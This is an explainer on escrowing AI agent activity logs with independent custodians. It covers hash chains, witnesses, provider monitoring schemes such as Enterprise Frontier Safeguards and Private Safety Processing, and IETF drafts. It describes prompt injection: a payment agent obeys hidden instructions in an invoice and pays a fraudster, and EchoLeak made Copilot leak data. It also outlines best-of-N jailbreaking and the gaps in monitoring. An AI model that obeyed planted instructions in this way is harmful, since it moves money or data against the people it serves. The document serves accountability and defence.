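# Third-party escrow of AI agent activity logs

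## What escrow of agent logs means

In third-party escrow of AI agent activity logs, an organisation encrypts a record of what an AI agent did and places it with an independent custodian. This preserves the record while keeping almost everyone from reading it. The parties agree in advance which events will open it, such as an incident, a court order or a request from a regulator. An AI agent here means software built around an AI model that acts with little supervision, sending email or moving money through outside programs called tools.

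Suppose a bank, the operator, runs an agent that pays suppliers on behalf of its business customers. The agent opens an invoice with hidden text telling it to pay a different account, and it sends the money to a fraudster. The agent's model comes from an AI company, the provider, under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, so the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing them. The payment network has a record that money moved, but only the bank has a record of why. The customer and the bank's supervisor both want to see that record. But the bank may be liable for the loss, and nothing stops it from trimming or deleting the record first. Even if the bank leaves the record intact, it has no easy way to prove that it did.

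### What the log contains

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an activity log as a record of all of an agent's inputs and outputs. For the model, these are the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's request, outside material such as web pages, the model's written reasoning, and its final answers and actions. An agent also has scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes material between the model, the user and the tools. Ezell and colleagues want logs for each scaffolding component as well: the filters, the code that parses the model's output, and the calls to outside services and their results. If a second model checks the first one's work, it needs a log too. Metadata such as timestamps, anonymised session identifiers and component identifiers links the entries.

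In the bank's case, the log would hold the invoice as the agent received it, the agent's reasoning between reading and paying, the result of any filter, and the payment call with its amount and account number. Without the invoice text, an investigator can see that the payment was wrong but can't tell whether the agent followed a planted instruction or misread the invoice. Ezell and colleagues find the same gap in the public advisories on EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the advisories leave out the material that would explain why the agent complied, such as intermediate prompts and reasoning traces.

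Even a full log leaves some things out. A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action, and a browser agent's log may not show which terms somebody accepted in an earlier session. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on incident reporting for agents, points out that manipulated text in a model's context (its input) may exist only during the run. An operator therefore has to capture it then.

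Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs for a default initial period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. They would allow a longer initial period where incidents are more likely or more serious, and their examples include agents that help with financial decisions or have access to accounts for making purchases. An incident report could include a redacted log, and investigators could get fuller logs on request. Ezell and colleagues concede that a fuller investigation may be impossible where a customer has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. They suggest strict eligibility criteria for these agreements, which could reduce misuse but would not help investigators when the customer is a bank, since a bank is likely to qualify.

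*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, made the general case for activity logs. Two of its points matter for escrow. Both tool providers and deployers can keep logs, so the bank's file need not be the only record of an event. Some harms also surface long after an agent has stopped running, so its logs may have to be kept well beyond that point.

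### The pressure to delete

Confidentiality is a reason to limit what is logged and who can see it. Chan and colleagues observe that if agents take over a wide range of human activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. A government or company with access to the logs could use them for surveillance. Business customers already ask for services that log nothing, and providers compete to offer them.

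The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation, calls the resulting dilemma the "Telemetry Paradox" in its comments to NIST, the US standards agency, on the security of AI agents. In one of its examples, a hospital uses an agent to help process insurance claims. The hospital needs records of the agent's tool calls and reasoning traces to detect planted instructions and billing anomalies, but those records can contain protected health information, and US health-privacy law limits its use to the minimum necessary. In another example, a software company's agent works across many customers' systems, and each customer's contract may set a different deletion date for the same stream of logs.

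Regulators also press firms both to adopt safeguards and to keep less data. The US Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, and it ordered the alcohol-delivery company Drizly to delete data that no longer served a legitimate business purpose. European data protection law requires security measures and also limits how much personal data organisations collect and how long they keep it. ICLE argues that firms respond by logging too little, because the losses from sparse logs are spread out and hard to trace, while a privacy violation is a discrete event that someone can sue over. This is plausible, but ICLE relies on investment models and studies of regulation in other markets, and it doesn't measure how much agent logging firms forgo.

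ICLE proposes clearer definitions of which records security requires. Escrow instead keeps the record and restricts who can read it and when. This solves only part of the problem, because an encrypted log of a customer's dealings is still a stored record about that customer. A legal limit on storage may still apply to it, and a contract with a deletion clause has to allow for the escrowed copy.

### Roles and terms

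In ordinary escrow, a neutral party holds money or documents until a stated condition is met. Escrow of agent logs involves four roles. The depositor, here the bank, hands over the records, and the custodian stores them. A key holder, who need not be the custodian, can decrypt them. The requester, perhaps the defrauded customer or the bank's supervisor, asks for their release. These parties have to settle five things before the first deposit.

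| Choice | Possible terms for the bank | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank deposits | The full log, or only fingerprints of its entries | Whether the custodian can supply the evidence or only help to check someone else's copy |
| Who stores it | A records company with no stake in the bank | Whether the bank can reach the file after an incident |
| Who can decrypt it | One law firm, or several key holders acting together | Whether the custodian, or a thief who breaks in, can read it |
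| What triggers release | A loss above a set sum, a court order, a supervisor's request | How easily a merely curious or hostile requester gets in |
| When the custodian destroys it | After two years, unless a case is open | How late a claim can come, and how long customers stay exposed |

The effects of escrow also depend heavily on whether the bank keeps its own copy. If it does, it can survive losing the deposit, and it can compare the two files to check that they still match. But escrow then adds little secrecy, because a litigant or an intruder can go after the bank's readable copy. If the deposit is the only copy, escrow does provide secrecy, since not even the bank's own staff can browse old entries. However, the bank's engineers can no longer use the log to find faults, and a lost key or a failed custodian destroys the evidence permanently. An arrangement can easily change from one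 type to the other. For example, a bank that deletes its readable logs after 30 days and leaves sealed ones with a custodian for two years has two copies for the first month and only the sealed copy after that.

The provider could be the depositor instead. Under zero data retention (ZDR), it would have to seal each exchange while processing it and then delete its own copy, and the contract would have to permit this. The deposit would be useful because the bank did not write it. However, it would show only what passed through the model, not what the bank's scaffolding did next.

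Escrow proves only what a log contained when the custodian received it. If the log arrives a week after the transfer it records, escrow can't show whether anyone changed the log during that week. More frequent deposits shorten this gap but don't eliminate it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a design in which records stay in memory until they leave the host machine, so a crash can erase them first.

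### Encryption, fingerprints and their limits

Encryption turns readable data into data that looks random, and a key, which is a long number, turns it back. Many systems use a matched pair of keys, in which the public key locks data and only the private key can unlock it. The bank could lock each entry with a public key while the key holder keeps the matching private key. The bank could then keep adding entries but couldn't reopen the locked ones, though it would have seen their contents before locking them. A later section shows how to split a private key so that several key holders must cooperate to use it.

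A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits whatever the length of the input, and changing one digit of an account number gives an entirely different result. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the data, except by guessing the data and checking whether the fingerprints match. To protect a whole log, software chains the fingerprints together:

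h₁ = H(entry₁), and after that hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, and each fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it. If someone alters entry 40, h₄₀ and every later fingerprint change. But the bank holds the whole log, so it can recalculate everything from entry 40 onwards. At least one old fingerprint must therefore be kept where the bank cannot alter it. For this reason, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) includes a checkpoint held by another party in the minimum evidence for a claim that logs are tamper-proof. Once a custodian has h₁₀₀, the bank cannot rewrite any of the first hundred entries without creating a mismatch.

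Besides the bank's management, a malicious tool could also alter the logs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write to a simple log file, which such a tool can overwrite. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes, it does not require logs that reveal tampering.

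A checkpoint protects a log's integrity, meaning that recorded entries have not changed since the agent or its software wrote them. It does not show that the log is complete, meaning that it contains everything it should. If an agent makes a payment and never logs it, the chain is still intact. As Zhao writes, "No field reveals an event that was never written". The only way to test completeness is to compare the log with a record that the agent does not write.

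Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Under the firm's policy, approval means a grant issued by a separate authorization server. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed it in the chat window, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the server has no grant that covers it. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the firm's claim. For another email, the agent's log lists no grant and a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour, so an auditor cannot tell whether the email was approved. For the bank, the equivalent of the mail gateway is the payment network. Matching the network's list of transfers against the agent's log, in both directions, would expose an unlogged payment but not an unlogged reading of a customer's file, because reading a file leaves no trace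 on the network.

Confidentiality, which means that only entitled people can read the log, is in tension with availability, which means that they can get it when they need it. Some designs favour confidentiality and put only fingerprints (hashes) of the records beyond the operator's control. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a shared ledger stores hashes of each input and output. In an investigation, the parties produce the original content and investigators check it against the ledger. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) sketches a similar inquiry that re-hashes retained records and compares them with earlier commitments. Storing only hashes takes little storage and reveals little, but it depends on the operator still having the records. If the bank has deleted its log, the hashes show that something once existed but can't be used to recover it.

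A penalty can partly make up for this. Under the scheme in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, if a user holds a signed checkpoint for a record that the agent's provider can no longer reproduce, the claim is decided against the provider. That may compensate a customer, but an investigator still has no explanation of the transfer. Keeping an explanation available requires depositing the full encrypted log.

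### Direct proposals

Very few people have proposed escrow for agent logs, and no independent escrow of them appears to be in operation as of late 2026. A later section covers the few published designs that send agent records to an outside custodian. The phrase "data escrow" can also mean something else. *Enabling Personal Dataflow Sovereignty via Bolt-on Data Escrow* (2024), for example, uses it for software that sits between phone apps and a person's contacts, photos or health records.

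Several works each propose one part of an escrow arrangement. Ezell and colleagues say that no dedicated, secure infrastructure exists for detailed incident data, and they call for confidential reporting channels or repositories. These would store data after an incident but would not take sealed deposits before one. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts, in which accountable representatives decide how others may use people's data, and suggest that a third-party adjudicator could approve access to identifiable records. This provides a procedure for releasing logs but no custodian to hold them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct an agent's actions during and after a run, but leaves the deployer (the bank in the opening example) to protect the logs.

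In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a legal and technical architecture that ties each registered agent to an identified legal person and checks its actions against machine-readable contracts as it runs. They argue that without such infrastructure, existing legal processes will be badly inadequate for tracing the evidence to whoever should be liable. But registering the responsible person does not by itself keep a log safe, and the bank's customer would still depend on the bank for the record of what the agent read.

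The arrangement closest in structure to log escrow holds identities. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system, built and due for public launch in the third quarter of 2026, that links each agent to a verified person or organisation without telling the businesses it deals with who that is. The Ministry of Public Security holds the verified identity, and the State Information Center, a separate government body, holds the link between the agent and a pseudonym. Neither can identify the agent's owner alone, so an investigating authority has to compel both through legal process. This would not settle the bank's case, since everyone already knows whose agent made the payment and the dispute is over what the agent read and did.

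He and his colleagues, two of whom work at institutions behind the system, acknowledge its weakness. The separation is organisational, with no mathematical barrier, so a state that can compel both agencies can always combine the halves. They argue that the split still helps because compulsion leaves a procedural trail in two places. Their paper predates the launch and reports no measurements, so that benefit is untested. Escrowed logs would have the same weakness. Two key holders who answer to the same government would protect the bank's customers much better from a rogue employee or a thief than from that government.

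## Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026: logs held by the customer

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer some business customers an arrangement in which the customer stores the logs and automated software searches them for misuse. The customer is the agent's operator, like the bank in the opening example. In 2026 the two AI providers had to settle several of the questions that escrow raises, such as where the records are stored, who can decrypt them and who may look at them.

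### The 30-day rule

Until June 2026, a bank with a zero data retention (ZDR) contract could use Anthropic's models without Anthropic keeping its prompts. That changed with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. From 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required all prompts and outputs for both models to be kept for 30 days, whether the customer bought access directly or through a cloud company. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the rule overrode earlier ZDR agreements.

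Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can't be detected by looking at one request at a time. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A spying or extortion campaign may also consist of requests that each look harmless. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave a similar example in a briefing covered by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. The use of stolen credentials is also hard to detect, because a thief's requests can look like the company's own. To detect any of these patterns, a system has to keep some information about earlier requests.

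The June rule gave Anthropic most of the roles in an escrow arrangement. For customers who bought directly, Anthropic was the custodian. It held the keys unless a customer added its own, and it decided when to open the records. By default no employee could read them, but a small group of approved reviewers could if an automated system flagged a conversation. A log the reviewers could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required otherwise. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years.

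The same analysis reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, also declined because it did not want to expose its private test questions. Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that its business could suffer, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. It still called retention essential for catching attacks that span many requests.

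### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it promised to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which would look for patterns across conversations without showing them to OpenAI's staff. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

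After a customer's request reaches the model, the content goes into encrypted storage that the customer controls or, in a second version, into OpenAI's storage under keys that the customer controls. Automated software reads related conversations together. If it finds a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff still can't open the conversation, though the customer may choose to share it, for instance to appeal. The one exception in the August post is for images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report them.

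PSP began to roll out in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. By late November OpenAI's developer documentation listed both versions. "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" requires the customer to set up its own storage. "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", formerly called Eyes Off, keeps encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law".

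That last phrase seems hard to reconcile with the August preview. If only the customer can unlock the logs, OpenAI's staff could not review them in response to a legal demand without the customer's help. The entry on Private Retention doesn't identify the key holder and refers readers to an appendix of a technical white paper for details.

The documentation also makes ZDR's privacy promise conditional. After written notice, OpenAI may declare a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer and move that customer to Private Retention. A harsher setting, Safety Retention, applies where OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. Under it, OpenAI may keep conversations that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read them. OpenAI can therefore become able to read a ZDR customer's conversations, but only from the notice onwards, and records of earlier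 ones exist only where the customer stored them.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic said it had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. A public beta opened on 23 November.

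Under EFS, the 30-day requirement still applies, but the records go to the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access policies. Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copies. The records can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and responses, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation.

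Anthropic's software then searches the stored records for work on cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, described "occasional 15-minute scans" to Bloomberg's Rachel Metz. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains.

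When the software flags transcripts, it creates a report called a Safety Case. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) says the report contains harm categories, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. In September, Anthropic said only that flags go directly to the customer. By November, Metz had reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic also gets an alert, without access to the related data. This makes EFS similar to OpenAI's design, in which the provider learns of a possible problem but can't read the conversation.

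Exame reports that the customer controls the keys, yet the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. The security team may have to look up flagged conversations in separate logs, or Anthropic may supply a tool for opening the stored records. If the team has to rely on separate logs, a customer that keeps none would have little to investigate after receiving an alert.

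In late November, EFS was open only to eligible organisations and did not yet support Microsoft's cloud. Everyone else remained under the June rule, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* had by then extended to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Since September, Anthropic had also let eligible customers use the Fable models for internal business with full ZDR while they waited for EFS, though it could withdraw this at any time. Anthropic kept no copy of these customers' logs and did not require them to keep one, so it was prepared to go without the cross-session check for a while, though its real-time filters continued to run.

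Both companies' schemes also leave some agents uncovered. EFS covers requests through Anthropic's standard Messages interface but does not automatically cover Claude Managed Agents sessions, uploaded files or batch job results. OpenAI's documentation lists its agents interface as ineligible for both ZDR and Private Retention. A bank that uses a provider's ready-made agent service might therefore not be covered, even if it could be by building its agent on the standard interface.

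| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI: ZDR with PSP | OpenAI: Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud account | In storage the customer controls | On OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Who controls the keys | The provider, or the customer as an option | The customer | The customer | The customer, according to the August preview |
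| Who receives a flag | Anthropic | The customer; Anthropic gets an alert without content | The customer; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Whether the provider's staff can read content | Approved reviewers can after a flag | No, according to Anthropic | No, apart from suspected child abuse images | Only where the law requires it |

### How software reads what staff cannot

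Each of these designs requires a program to read the conversations in plain text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is a different claim from "our systems can't see it". When that analysis appeared in early September, neither company had explained how its software would unlock data that its staff could not.

One possibility is ordinary access control. The program has the key, the company forbids its staff to use it, and outsiders have to trust the company. Confidential computing offers a stronger barrier. A processor encrypts the memory of an isolated area so that even an administrator of the machine can't read it. The processor also signs a statement identifying the software running there, a process called attestation. A customer's key store could check this statement and release the decryption key only to a program the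 customer had approved.

OpenAI is at least exploring this route. Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds its privacy infrastructure, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support safety checks without routine human access. Tetali lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are a particular concern for the designs above. OpenAI sees only a category and a severity because the program sends nothing else, and a later version could send more. A customer would need some way to inspect each new version before giving it the key.

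On 25 November OpenAI announced a pilot of a related product, Private Inference. ZDR governs what happens after the model has answered, but the provider's machines still handle readable text while the model is working. Private Inference is meant to close this gap by running the model inside attested hardware. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a small group of business customers is testing an alpha version and that OpenAI has given no date for general release. *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical implementation, the testers or the price.

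Customers using confidential computing would still have to trust several parties. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* lists the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring systems. Confidential computing would also make customer-held logs more important, because a provider that can't read a conversation even while the model is answering can't supply a readable copy after an incident.

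OpenAI had promised its white paper on PSP for September. Its documentation cites that paper and a setup guide, but neither appears to be openly available as of late November 2026, so they may answer some of these questions only for customers. As of early September, neither company had disclosed exactly what its monitoring counts as a cyberattack or as unsafe, or published an independent audit of its design. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted that Anthropic had not said how long a stretch of traffic its software examines at once, which matters if an attacker spaces requests out. Anthropic also had not argued that detection needs 30 days in particular.

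### How this differs from escrow

Suppose the bank's payment agent runs on Fable under EFS when it pays the fraudster. The encrypted record in the bank's cloud account would probably contain the invoice, which the agent passed to the model, and the model's instruction to pay. ZDR at the provider would have left far less. But the bank holds both the record and the key, and it may be a subject of the investigation. Neither its defrauded customer nor Anthropic has a right under EFS to see the record. The monitoring may not flag the payment, since one misdirected payment looks little like a cyberattack or a stolen password. After 30 days, Anthropic's rule no longer requires the bank to keep anything.

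The record's integrity is also uncertain. Public descriptions of EFS mention a customer-controlled audit log, but no fingerprint held by an outside party. If the bank's staff can't read the stored format, they would struggle to edit an entry convincingly. They could still delete one, and might be able to use the identifiers in a Safety Case to find it. Anthropic's software might detect the deletion on its next scan, but neither the announcement nor the coverage of the beta says whether it checks for missing records.

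The customer decides whether to release the logs, although the provider has some leverage. OpenAI can act against an account based only on the category and severity, and a customer that wants to appeal may have to show what the conversation contained. Anthropic's enforcement systems also still apply. This pressure works on a customer that wants to keep using the model, but it does little for a third party the customer has harmed, because that person has no service to withdraw.

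### The argument over customer custody

Large customers had practical reasons to want to hold the logs themselves. Anthropic reports that adding another trusted data vendor is a lot of work for these customers, who must tell all their own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storing and auditing sensitive data. Many must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They did not mind human review of flagged conversations, but wanted their own staff to do it, since those staff already have the training and clearance. The Next Web notes that for European buyers, retention by the provider is also awkward to approve under EU data protection law.

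Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief at Wells Fargo, praised the result: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." His bank helped shape the design, and Help Net Security cautions that the customers Anthropic consulted were a self-selected group of large buyers. Still, their objections are specific and plausible, and most would also apply to an independent escrow company, which would be another new vendor to disclose and put under contract. Encrypting the logs before deposit would ease the worry about who can read them, but the people who opened them after an incident would again be outsiders without the bank's clearances.

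The case against customer custody depends on who has done wrong. If a thief is using the company's stolen credentials, the company is the victim and has good reason to investigate, so sending it the alert makes sense. If the company's agent has harmed someone else, a thorough investigation could expose the company to a legal claim. If the company, or someone on its security team, is behind the misuse, the alert warns the suspect. The provider would see only a category and whatever the customer chose to report back.

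A customer that holds the logs also has to staff the alert queue and pay for storage. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of the consultancy Greyhound Research said of OpenAI's preview that zero retention moves the forensic burden without removing it. He thought the architecture was feasible and that the difficulty lay in verification. He also pointed out that PSP detects misuse but does not give a company a forensic record, and OpenAI has not claimed that it does.

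Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises complete privacy, "the same as a zero data retention policy". That is a fair description of what Anthropic keeps, but a customer that previously stored nothing must now hold 30 days of sensitive conversations, which an intruder could try to steal. By early September, neither company had said whether a court could obtain the customer's logs in a suit against the provider. Moving logs to the customer also affects duties under the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep only those automatically generated logs that are under their control.

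Customer custody therefore deals well with the fear that the provider will read too much, but it does little for the bank's defrauded customer. As a small addition, the software that scans the records could also send a daily fingerprint of them to an outside party, so that later edits could be detected. The bank could still refuse to open the records, or delete them all and accept the resulting suspicion.

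## Published designs that give agent records to an outside custodian

A bank gives up a little control over its own evidence when it sends a daily fingerprint of its log to an outsider. Three designs published in 2026 would have it give up more. One sends signed records to an independent custodian. Another has the services that an agent calls write the records, and the third encrypts each event with a separate key and posts fingerprints to a public blockchain. Each design supplies some parts of an escrow system, but none is complete. All three rely on hash chains or similar structures.

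### What a chain of fingerprints can detect

Suppose the bank's agent writes five chained log entries while handling the fraudulent invoice. The short fingerprints below are invented.

| Entry | What it records | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated after an edit to entry 3 | Log rebuilt without entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice arrives | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | The agent looks up the supplier's usual account | b402 | b402 | b402 |
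| 3 | A filter warns that the account numbers differ | 19fa | d35b | (deleted) |
| 4 | The agent pays the new account | e86d | 66e0 | 52c7 |
| 5 | The agent emails a confirmation | 03b9 | f71c | a1f4 |

If the bank changes the warning to "accounts match" and leaves the stored fingerprints alone, anyone who recalculates the chain will get d35b where the file has 19fa, and will find that every later fingerprint mismatches too. But if the bank deletes the warning and recalculates the fingerprints for the payment and the email, the four remaining entries form a consistent chain.

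Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article on an open-source logging package by Brian Kuan, describes an outside checkpoint that exposes the rebuilt log. A witness periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint, which are 5 and 03b9 in this example. The rebuilt log has four entries and ends in a1f4, so it fails the comparison. Adding a harmless fifth entry would correct the count but not the fingerprint. A checker can also use the stored count to find the entry to compare after the log grows. When the log has 500 entries, the fifth must still have the fingerprint 03b9.

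The witness still can't detect actions that the software never logged. If the agent also opened another customer's file and no entry was made, the numbers would match anyway. If the bank deletes the warning and rebuilds the log before the witness next collects the log's numbers, the witness will store the new numbers as genuine. And if a later comparison fails, two numbers aren't enough to identify which entry changed.

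Kuan hopes to fund the package by running a hosted witness service. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) reports a similar commercial product for gateways that sit between agents and their tools. The product sends fingerprints of the logs to a transparency log, an append-only record that outsiders can check, and separately administered witnesses confirm that nobody has rewritten or shortened that record. The readable logs stay with the customer, so an investigator still has to ask the customer for them.

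### Emirdag's Evidence Custodian

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) comes closest to describing an escrow company. The operator signs a record of each important action and submits it to an "Evidence Custodian", an independent party with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. Auditors, regulators, insurers and business partners can then check the records without the operator's help.

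The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. It builds on SCITT, an IETF framework for logs of signed statements, but is not itself a standard. Emirdag submitted it as an individual in April 2026, and no working group had adopted it as of late July. It was due to expire on 15 October, and it is unclear whether Emirdag renewed it. Emirdag's *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (2026) sets out the same record format for general use. Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, publishes that specification openly but keeps its custody infrastructure proprietary, so the company stands to gain if the format spreads. Neither document reports a trial.

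Under the draft, an operator must create one record for every "material action", such as moving money, entering a contract, accessing regulated data or making a decision that affects someone's rights. For the bank's payment, the record would include the time, the agent's identifier and the tools it called, and could include the agent's permissions and the payment reference. The invoice and the result would appear only as fingerprints. The operator could also include a fingerprint of the model's reasoning and short summaries with sensitive details removed.

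The chain has two additions to the basic formula:

content hash = SHA-256(record)

chain hash = SHA-256(content hash, previous chain hash, time of action, agent identifier)

These values travel in a header outside the record. A checker can therefore confirm the stated agent, time and order without opening the record.

Before accepting a record, the custodian checks the bank's signature, the link to the previous record and the sequence number, which must be one higher than the last. It also rejects any record that arrives more than 300 seconds after its stated capture time. For each record it accepts, the custodian returns a signed receipt with the chain hash, the sequence number and when it admitted the record. If the custodian later alters the chain, anyone who holds an earlier receipt can expose the change.

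The 300-second rule relies on a capture time supplied by the bank's own software, so a dishonest bank could write a record days late and give it a fresh timestamp. Only the admission time is independent of the bank. The sequence numbers can also be unbroken when a record is missing, because if the software never creates a record of the payment, the next action takes the next number. Emirdag treats a gap in the numbers as evidence of suppression, but the companion specification goes further and equates an unbroken sequence with "no omissions". Emirdag also acknowledges that an operator and a custodian acting together could fabricate or suppress evidence without outsiders noticing.

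The custodian never receives the invoice, but it can read the records, because the draft does not require the bank to encrypt them. It would see what kinds of action the agent takes, when and with which tools, along with any summaries the bank includes. The headers alone show how busy the agent is, so Emirdag recommends restricting access to them as strictly as to the records.

For payments and regulated data, the bank must replace at least one sensitive field with a marker and record a fingerprint of the original value. Someone who has the original can then prove what the field contained. However, many such values are easy to guess, and a guess can be checked against the fingerprint. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer could fingerprint all of them within minutes. Mixing a secret random value into each fingerprint would prevent this,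 but the format does not include one.

Other proposals are competing for attention at the IETF. Toraman revised another individual draft, *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026), in August. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), Kühlewind requested an exploratory session on auditing agents, which the IETF declined in July. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes an AUDIT session that took place at the IETF's later meeting in San Francisco. The IETF agenda set aside time for the scope and charter of possible work and ruled out presentations of particular solutions. The IETF is therefore probably some way from agreeing on a format.

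### Receipts from the services an agent calls

In Emirdag's design, the bank still writes every record. In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the services the agent calls, such as the payment network, write the records instead. The idea, as with a notary, is that a record carries more weight if an independent party who was present wrote it.

Figuera's protocol, Sello, uses the agent's authorization token, a signed credential that the agent shows to each service. The token contains the public key of the agent's owner, the person or organisation the agent acts for. When the agent requests a payment, the payment network checks the token, makes or refuses the payment, and writes a receipt. The network encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, signs the result with its own private key and submits it to a public transparency log. The owner later searches the log for the token's receipts,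 checks their signatures and decrypts them.

In the running example, the owner could be the bank's business customer. The bank runs the agent but has neither the payment network's signing key, which it would need to forge a receipt, nor the customer's private key, which it would need to read one. But if the bank issues the tokens and puts its own key in them instead of the customer's, only the bank can read the receipts.

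Each 467-byte receipt records the type of action, the time, whether the action succeeded, and fingerprints of what the service received and returned. The customer would need a copy of the payment instruction to compare with the fingerprint. The receipt would not show why the agent paid, because the payment network never received the invoice. Figuera presents receipts as a complement to ordinary agent logs and suggests comparing the two to find discrepancies.

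If the owner loses the private key, all past receipts become permanently unreadable, because neither the services nor the log has a copy. The signatures would still be valid, so the owner could show that the receipts exist but couldn't read them. Figuera leaves key escrow and recovery out of the first version.

Figuera also sketches an extension that comes closer to escrow, in which a service could encrypt each receipt to both the owner and a regulator, so that the regulator could read it without the owner's cooperation. The sketch includes no release trigger, so the regulator could read any receipt at any time unless the second key belonged to several holders who had to act together.

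Sello protects against missing records better than a witness can, because a bank that deletes a payment from its own log can't delete the payment network's receipt. However, an agent leaves no receipt when it acts without calling a participating service. The log's operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and each of the ten would pass every check. The first version of Sello therefore does not guarantee a complete set. Figuera suggests that log operators sign a statement that their answer is exhaustive, that owners download the whole log, or that services submit receipts to several logs.

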